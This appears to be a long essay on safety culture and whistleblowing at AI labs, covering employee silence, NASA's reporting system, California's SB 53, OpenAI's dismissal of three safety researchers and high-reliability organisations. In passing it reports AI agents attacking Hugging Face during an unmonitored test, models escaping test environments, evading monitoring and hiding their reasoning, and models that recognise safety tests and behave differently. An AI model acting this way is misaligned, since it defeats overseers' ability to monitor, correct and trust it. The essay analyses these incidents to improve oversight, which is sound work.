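Staff can explain a decision like the one on 27 June only if they feel safe talking about it. Speaking up matters even more before something goes wrong, because a norm restrains a company only if somebody who notices a shortcut can say so and get the decision changed. Suppose a colleague reads the log of the engineer who asked the model only two fifths of the questions. The colleague needs to be able to object without losing his job or his colleagues' goodwill. But the model will still go out on Friday unless somebody with the power to delay it listens to him. Boisjoly was allowed to object the night before Challenger's launch, and did, but he had no power to stop it.

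### Why employees keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 34 of whom could recall an important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, which would damage relationships they valued. Some feared punishment, and others thought that speaking up would change nothing. Forty interviews can't show how common silence is, but they do show why some employees stay silent. A law against retaliation can stop a manager from firing someone for raising a concern, but it can't stop colleagues from seeing that person as a complainer or make anyone act on the concern.

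In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson describe unspoken rules people follow about when it is safe to speak up. One is never to embarrass the boss in front of others, and another is to have solid data or a solution before mentioning a problem. Detert and Edmondson argue that people learn these rules from earlier experience of authority, so some stay quiet even under a manager who would welcome their concerns. The rule about data is especially hard to satisfy in an AI lab. A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its reasoning may be unable to prove it, just as Boisjoly could not quantify the danger he feared from the cold.

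Employees' fears about speaking up have some basis. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) found that managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who challenged existing practice than to those who made supportive suggestions, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas. AI researchers have an advantage over most employees because rival labs want to hire them. But many also hold shares in their employer, so a scandal or a delayed release could cost them money.

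### How pilots report mistakes

American aviation tries to get people to report safety problems by sending their reports to an organisation that cannot punish them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So since 1976, NASA has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for.

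Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA safety reports with their names on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then return the strip as proof of reporting and remove anything else that could identify the sender before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

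The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have sent the report within ten days, not have broken the rule deliberately, and have no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

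A reporting system on these terms would protect an engineer at an AI lab who misread a test plan, but not one who knowingly skipped most of the questions. A colleague who reported her would need confidentiality more than immunity, because he would have done nothing wrong. NASA's system gives people a safe way to report hazards, but NASA cannot order anyone to fix them. That is left to the FAA, the airlines and the manufacturers.

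### From exit agreements to the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his shares so he could criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then released most former staff from the agreements.

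The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

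### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, made some of these requests law from January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not punish an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

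The Act also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that her team skipped a test required by the framework is reporting a violation of the Act. If the framework doesn't mention the test, the Act protects her only if skipping it creates a catastrophic danger.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They exclude contractors and engineers on other teams who notice a problem, though an older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside safety organisations such as METR.

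Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and give their officers and directors quarterly briefings, which might ease the fear that nobody will act. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

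Staff who report concerns to California's attorney general can reach an official willing to take legal action. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

Little is known about how well the internal channels work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. There seems to be no public survey of how many lab employees know about these channels, have used them or received a useful answer. A lab could easily run one, and under SB 53 its directors should already have some of the figures.

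### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni after a disagreement over models' written reasoning, which labs monitor for signs of trouble. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang among its co-authors, arguing that companies should preserve their ability to monitor this reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that by summer 2026 some AI company workers were discussing models that could reason longer while writing less of their reasoning down.

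Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry.

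On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team suspected Greenblatt of leaking to the site. The team asked several employees, including these three, about their contacts with him. It also asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

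### What the two sides dispute

The two sides mostly agree on these events but disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. In the statement reproduced by the Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders accused the researchers of violating the company's policies on sensitive information. They also alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, but did not say what it was. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They deny being The Information's source, and so does Greenblatt. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company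 secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both points are reasonable, because messages that delete themselves are harder to steal but also leave an employer unable to check what somebody told an outsider.

The researchers also say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove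 it almost a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its case against Wang harder to understand. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

The last dispute is over why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denies this, and a research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. That statement is weak evidence of agreement, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, because OpenAI would have said the same whether or not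 it meant it.

### Which account is more convincing?

The timing fits either account. The researchers had criticised the industry's direction for weeks before they were dismissed, but the leak investigation could plausibly explain why the dismissals came when they did. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October, federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

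A similar case in 2024 makes OpenAI's account harder to accept without evidence. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that April. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. That case is also disputed, so it doesn't establish a pattern, but in both years OpenAI accused safety researchers of leaking and did not publish its evidence.

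Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. To find out, an investigator would need to compare them with other employees who had used unapproved apps to talk to outsiders, for example about a business deal. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other people, but the company has not explained how these three differed from the others.

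According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. By late November, no independent body had published a finding on who was right.

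SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers for messaging Greenblatt, because neither Redwood nor METR is an authority named in the Act. It might have protected them for raising concerns with managers, if they reasonably believed that less readable models posed a danger on the scale the Act requires. A court case would then depend on OpenAI's real reasons for the dismissals.

### Who may talk to the assessors?

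Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has counted how many employees feel this way. But employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so a cautious person will avoid more than OpenAI may have meant to forbid. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

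OpenAI limits how its staff can talk to at least one of its new assessors, Apollo Research. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. The assessors can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI says there are not yet any standards for programmes like this.

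These rules are clearer than those the dismissed researchers had to interpret, but they prevent most staff from talking to Apollo confidentially. An employee who thinks her manager shortened a test cannot tell Apollo without OpenAI finding out that she made contact. A pilot who reports a problem to NASA, by contrast, is assured that her employer won't find out she did so.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the programme welcome but well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, and none is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic's agreement with METR is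 broader, since employees are to share information freely except about model design, which OpenAI was also guarding.

### Criticising an employer in public

Before the dismissals, OpenAI's staff could criticise the company more freely than researchers at most large companies could. On 10 September, Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day, according to The Standard, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so.

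Wang was also one of 1,386 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. She guessed that the signers made up about 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading labs. Signing with a thousand others is safer than objecting alone, and people signing a letter about the whole industry don't have to accuse their own managers of skipping a test. Even so, many people were willing to put their concerns on record while working for the companies involved.

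In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

Employees can evidently argue for stopping the work that pays their salaries. But they also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic replied that it might slow down "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to do more work on security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply shows whether an employee's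 objection led to either change.

### Being heard without changing the decision

The clearest evidence that staff need more than permission to raise concerns comes from the months before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story republished by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

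The employees had overcome most of the obstacles identified in research on why staff stay silent. They saw the danger, put it in writing and reached the people in charge, and the Times does not report that anybody punished them. After the attack, OpenAI named the lack of monitoring on its hacking tests as one of the main causes. The company says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Executives may also have received many other warnings of harm that never happened, which nobody would report now. But their reported answer was about the release date, not whether the employees were right.

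Jan Leike made a similar complaint in 2024. He co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems, and resigned after disagreeing with the leadership about priorities for quite some time. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but he said the team was "struggling for compute", and his direct access to the company's leaders was not enough to secure more.

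Staff can change a lab's decisions when enough of them agree. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, and he returned within days. That dispute was about who should run the company, and several of its best-known safety researchers did not sign. If Wang's guess is right, about one employee in ten has publicly asked for slower development, far too few to put the same pressure on a lab.

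The evidence shows that many lab employees have had permission to speak, though at OpenAI that permission has looked less secure since October. There is much less evidence that they can change a decision. The pauses in 2026 might have begun with employees' objections, but neither lab has said so. In Michigan's intensive-care units, by contrast, a nurse who saw a doctor skip a precaution could stop the procedure without persuading anyone first. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule gives its responders similar authority when they receive a severe alert. The rule applies only after an alert, so it would not have helped the two employees who wrote to executives to complain that the monitoring itself was inadequate.

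## Do the lessons of nuclear plants and airlines carry over to AI labs?

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned the same week OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but the company was moving so fast that this was nearly impossible.

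### Robinson's case

Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI instead relies on iterative deployment, releasing AI systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use. Robinson thinks this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, and that learning from such failures may soon be too dangerous. He blames a culture of "extreme confidence" in which people expect to solve each problem when it arises, Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports.

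A former OpenAI employee asks labs to rely more on safety experts from other industries. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wants new science before anyone builds much more capable models, because current tests cannot show that a model will behave well when nobody is watching. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* explains his worry that a model may recognise a safety test, aim for a good score and then behave differently in real use.

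OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It also said, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses of 2026 support that claim, but several followed an incident, the pattern Robinson complains about. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether it would hire people from aviation or nuclear power.

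Aviation is an imperfect example for AI labs. In November 2026, a breakdown in air traffic control grounded every passenger plane in the United States. Los Angeles Times' *Who's to blame for tech outages?* (2026) blames this and other failures on years of skimping on maintenance, and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that redundancy is a cost with no near-term profit. Still, aviation has a safe state to return to when something fails, because a plane on the ground cannot crash. A lab can similarly stop a training run, but it cannot recall a stolen model.

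### The dispute over iterative deployment

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, responded to Robinson's essay by saying he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it might have made sense briefly in the days of GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reproduces the exchange that followed.

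An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told Brundage that iterative deployment had been a massive success. If AI has now become too dangerous to scale up much further, he argued, people learned this because companies had released it in steps. Brundage then narrowed his complaint to the release of products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up releases without speeding up learning. He thinks the term "iterative deployment" gave people "license to sloppiness", but he still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn in any other way.

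Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, mostly sided with Robinson. He called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices that had worked for 2025 models were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

Brundage's distinction suggests that roon is partly right, because some dangers appear only when millions of people use a product. But the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, after employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. OpenAI could have learned that lesson from the warnings, without a release or an attack.

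The industries Robinson admires also learned by trial and error. A commenter on Manheim's post *Safety culture for AI is important* looked into the history and concluded that people adopt a safety mindset only after a loss, usually of life. Robinson is in effect asking AI labs to borrow lessons that other industries learned from such losses. This can work only to the extent that AI fails in similar ways.

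### Manheim's obstacles after the incidents of 2026

In 2023, Manheim gave several reasons why AI companies would find it hard to build a safety culture. The incidents of 2026 have weakened some of those reasons more than others.

Safety cultures usually depend on agreement about the risks, and Manheim saw no such agreement in AI. People still disagree widely about the worst risks. In an article that Hindustan Times republished as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the Wall Street Journal reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. President Trump said that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen". But people who disagree about extinction can still agree that an AI agent should not break into another company. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called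 the case for slowing down a distraction, but he also said that labs running unsafe experiments should be shut down. Disagreement remains a serious obstacle to expensive precautions, because how long a delay is justified depends on how bad the outcome might be without it.

Manheim also argued that people pay more attention to dangers they face often or that could harm them personally, while most harms from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. But minor failures are no longer rare. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape test environments and evade monitoring. That gives them many near misses to study, although many of the incidents are probably trivial. The harm still falls mostly on others. A pilot who skips a check risks their own life, whereas OpenAI's engineers were in no danger when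 their agents attacked Hugging Face.

Personal danger may matter less than Manheim supposed. A commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, whose wife worked with the COVID virus in a high-security laboratory, says staff there had about a month of safety training, passed an exam and wore pressurised suits. They still put off changing a suit's filter or battery when the indicator showed it was due, and often worked all night without proper sleep to finish an experiment. The commenter thinks they relaxed, much as NASA's staff had, because nothing bad had happened before. This is one second-hand story, but these people had more reason to be careful than anyone at an AI lab.

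The lack of routines has shrunk more than any other obstacle. Checklists and drills keep safety in people's minds on days when nothing goes wrong, but Manheim thought that few AI risks suited them. The break-ins created obvious uses for both, and Anthropic's new checks on test environments and OpenAI's 30-minute rule are early examples. A lab could also occasionally send its on-call staff a fake alert, like a fire drill, and measure how long they take to stop the test. Drills won't prepare staff for a danger that nobody has imagined, though, and staff can tick off a checklist without checking anything, as some surgical teams did.

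Manheim traced the habits of AI companies to academia, where researchers share their work openly and few consider its risks, and to start-ups, which want to "move fast and break things". Labs have since lost much of the academic habit of openness and become far more secretive. The start-up habits seem stronger, since Robinson describes OpenAI as working in "perpetual sprints".

These habits are reasonable when mistakes do little harm. A member of the small team behind the website LessWrong, also commenting on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, says that the team works this way and once broke the site's front page with faulty code. The commenter doesn't consider this a great failure, but thinks the team would need a very different culture before anyone could trust it to build advanced AI. OpenAI would have to make the same change with thousands of employees and products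 already on sale, and Manheim warned that cultures are hard to change once they have formed.

His last complaint was that companies did not hire people who care about safety culture. Many lab employees now do care about safety, as the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show. But Robinson found a lack of experience in running something dangerous, and thezvi knows of no hires with that experience at Anthropic or Google either. A researcher who worries about safety may not know how to write a procedure that a tired colleague will follow. This lack of experience should be the easiest obstacle to remove, because labs can afford to hire almost anyone. But hiring a few reactor engineers will not change much if managers never let them delay a launch.

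### What high-reliability research takes for granted

Researchers call an organisation highly reliable if it runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recounts how research on such organisations began. After Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. Other researchers then studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid to see how people there avoided accidents. In 1999, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld summarised the findings as five habits.

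- Staff study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Managers bring together people with different training, so that somebody is likely to question the obvious explanation.
- A small group always watches what the system is doing and checks whether its known inputs explain it.
- Teams practise dealing with surprises, often by forming new teams at short notice.
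- Anybody can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of anomalies go to the whole organisation in the hope of reaching somebody who understands them.

The last habit might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. If the team that saw agents exchanging messages in May had told everyone, the leaders handling incidents in early July might have realised what was happening.

An AI lab could adopt all five habits, but the organisations in the original studies had advantages that a lab lacks, including technology that people understood well. A reactor's operators know roughly what temperature to expect at a given power, so they can recognise a wrong reading. A lab has to test a new model to find out what the model can do, and a strange result could be a fault in the test or a new ability.

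Their procedures also changed slowly. A carrier's crew lands aircraft the same way thousands of times, until the steps become habit. In a lab, a new model or tool can make a test procedure obsolete within months. The crew also knows within seconds whether a landing has worked, while Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its models. A model that behaves well only during tests might give no warning at all.

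These differences make it risky to copy a nuclear plant's procedures, but some safety habits may be even more useful in a lab. For example, being suspicious of a period without apparent problems matters most when failures can stay hidden for months.

The research also supports only part of Robinson's advice. He wants careful planning, but *Managing the Unexpected*, a book on these organisations, warns that plans can lead people to interpret events to fit their expectations. A commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* posted a summary of the book, but did not expect all of it to apply to an AI lab. In the summary's example, NASA staff played down the damage to the shuttle Columbia by classing it as a routine maintenance problem with the heat-shield tiles. Anthropic may have made a similar mistake when it first described its break-ins as closer to operational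 failures.

The evidence that the five habits prevent accidents is also weaker than the name "high-reliability" suggests. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had suffered disasters. According to Dietterich, who cites a book by Paul Scharre, the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one shot down an Iranian airliner. This shows that an organisation can adopt the habits deliberately, but not that the cruisers became safer.

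Dietterich concludes that people should not use AI for a high-risk task if the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. His example is the South Wales police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. It helped them catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also produced 2,451 false alarms. He thinks a police force could manage this by having people check every alarm, but an officer facing somebody who may be armed has no time to check. By this standard, labs should not let AI agents act faster than staff can investigate alerts.

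### Money, growth and the stock market

Manheim contrasted AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he thought a safety problem would stop everything. He overstated how readily those industries stop, as the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shows, but AI companies do face unusual commercial pressure.

Anthropic is the most interesting case because its founders left OpenAI largely over safety. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the seven founders started the company in 2021 and recruited most of their early staff from people already worried about AI. It now has more than 5,000 employees. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and closed that day worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled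 to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Five sources are too few to represent 5,000 people, and people who have left a company may judge it harshly. But growth could plausibly weaken a norm even if nobody opposes it. Emissions inspectors changed their conduct almost as soon as they moved to a new garage. New lab employees presumably learn from whoever sits nearby in the same way, and in a company growing this fast, those colleagues may be new too. Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with working hard on its culture, especially among technical staff. He has also met people there who think the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals, much like the confidence Robinson describes at OpenAI.

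Some of Anthropic's former allies are much harsher. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. They are judging the danger of its whole strategy of building advanced AI, so the criticism could be fair even if its staff never skipped a test. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and wants to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed.

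It is too early to know how the listing will affect safety, because Anthropic had been a public company for only nine days when Nolan's article appeared. Research on earnings pressure and injuries gives some reason to worry about the weeks before results are due. Listing can also help, because a public company must tell investors about its risks. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

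The Wall Street Journal's account shows rivalry affecting what researchers do even when they have no deadline. OpenAI's researchers tried to solve a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, and celebrated when they thought they had succeeded. That was harmless, but the same eagerness could make researchers impatient with a five-day safety test.

The article also notes that both companies issued their warnings around the time they filed to list their shares. Anthropic filed confidentially in June and announced three days later that it was on the way to AI that could improve itself, and that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders published similar plans and a similar warning, and the company announced its own filing the same day. Hindustan Times adds that some sceptics think both companies had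 financial reasons to delay their listings, so their calls for a slower pace are weak evidence of what they value.

A company in this position has trouble giving safety the "overriding priority" that INSAG asked for in 1991. One commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* argues that an organisation can have only one top priority. In the commenter's view, any other top priority will override safe working practices too often, but a company that puts those practices first will probably never become established. The post's author replied that a small group of leaders can pursue several goals, although any goal outside their top three is at risk of being abandoned. Anthropic did become established while calling itself safety-first, but people who think it has abandoned its principles would say this is weak evidence against the commenter's claim.

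### Can one lab be careful while its rivals are not?

The answer depends on how much the norm slows a lab down. Closing an internet connection before a hacking test takes almost no time. If a lab releases a model every two months and spends five extra days testing each one, it falls behind by about a month over a year, even if the testing holds up everything else. A rich company can survive that, and some customers may prefer a supplier that tests thoroughly. A six-month halt would put a lab much further behind, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unconditionally for this kind of reason.

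A careful lab may also lead its rivals to be more careful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In September 2026, Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators early access. Within days of the first warnings that month, the leaders of four large AI companies agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Examples of rivals copying a norm that requires months of work are harder to find.

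Coordination would help most with these norms, which can set a lab back against its rivals. If every lab had to halt at the same point, none would fall behind by stopping, and a manager could no longer argue that a rival would build the model anyway. Coordination would do little about easily fixed mistakes such as the missing filters on contractors' chats, which Anthropic could have added at any time.

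The nuclear industry had an easier problem than AI labs do. When American utilities began inspecting each other's nuclear plants, most had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers to a competitor when they closed a reactor for repairs. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers. If they agreed to halt development, each would gain by continuing in secret, so the agreement would need inspectors who could see how the labs were using their computers.

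The agreements so far are much weaker. In September, six companies promised the White House that they would "self-police". Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the companies should push for legally binding commitments, and described their leaders as well-meaning people trapped in a race to the bottom. The Trump administration worries that restrictions would help China, and a deal among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Huang pointed to civil and criminal liability as a restraint on companies whose agents go wrong. Because liability applies to every firm, it could reduce the advantage of carelessness without any agreement between them.

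### What if nobody knows how to make AI safe?

Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's culture is broken, but thinks the culture Robinson wants would not be enough. In thezvi, he calls it a culture of "robust prosaic safety", which would be far better than the present one but would still fail with superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. An airline's engineers know how to keep an aircraft safe, so its culture has to make sure they do it. But nobody knows how to make sure a superintelligence will do what its makers intend. A lab could run every test and act on every warning, and still build a model that had learned to deceive it.

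Robinson is closer to this view than Mowshowitz's criticism suggests. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, he said that making AI do what people intend is a scientific problem because "we don't know how", and in his essay he asks for that science to come before much more capable models. They disagree more about timing. Robinson says the need for safety experts from other industries is new, because the systems of six months ago were far less dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks labs should have prepared earlier, and that Robinson's remedy suits the models of six months ago better than those of six months from now.

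Conventional safety would still prevent errors that people already understand, such as leaving a hacking test unwatched. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need a new theory of AI to fix that. Careless work would also hinder research, because researchers learn little from an experiment that the agents have escaped. Mowshowitz accepts much of this, and thinks rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people who are determined to get around a rule will always find a way.

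Culture can also affect what a lab does when it doesn't know whether a model is safe. At a well-run nuclear plant, doubt about a reactor is a reason to keep it shut down. A lab with the same attitude would wait to train a much more capable model until researchers understood how to make it safe. But a lab that was only good at preventing ordinary accidents might take its clean record as a reason to go ahead, as NASA did with the space shuttle's O-rings.

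## What would show that a lab's safety culture had changed?

After a bad year, a lab may hire safety engineers from other industries, rewrite its rules and announce that its culture has changed. Outsiders can check this by reading what the lab publishes, surveying its staff, counting its incidents or sending in an assessor. The first three can easily mislead, because a lab's results on them can improve without it becoming any safer, or get worse even though it has.

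### What earned xAI its marks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades three equally weighted aspects of culture: the tone that leaders set, "risk culture" and "speak-up culture", which is whether staff can safely report problems. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 58% overall. It received 50% for tone, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also received 50% for risk culture, based on a line about surveying employees, although the survey would ask how they expected AI to develop, not whether they felt able to object to a decision. Its 75% for speak-up culture was based on two sentences, one letting staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and without retaliation, and the other saying they have whistleblower protections if they warn the government of an imminent threat.

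xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, the part of the assessment that covers safeguards. This was the lowest score of the twelve companies. Yet its score for speaking up was three times OpenAI's, because OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation. A company can add sentences like these to its framework with very little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary AI developer, includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture that a real developer could adapt in an afternoon.

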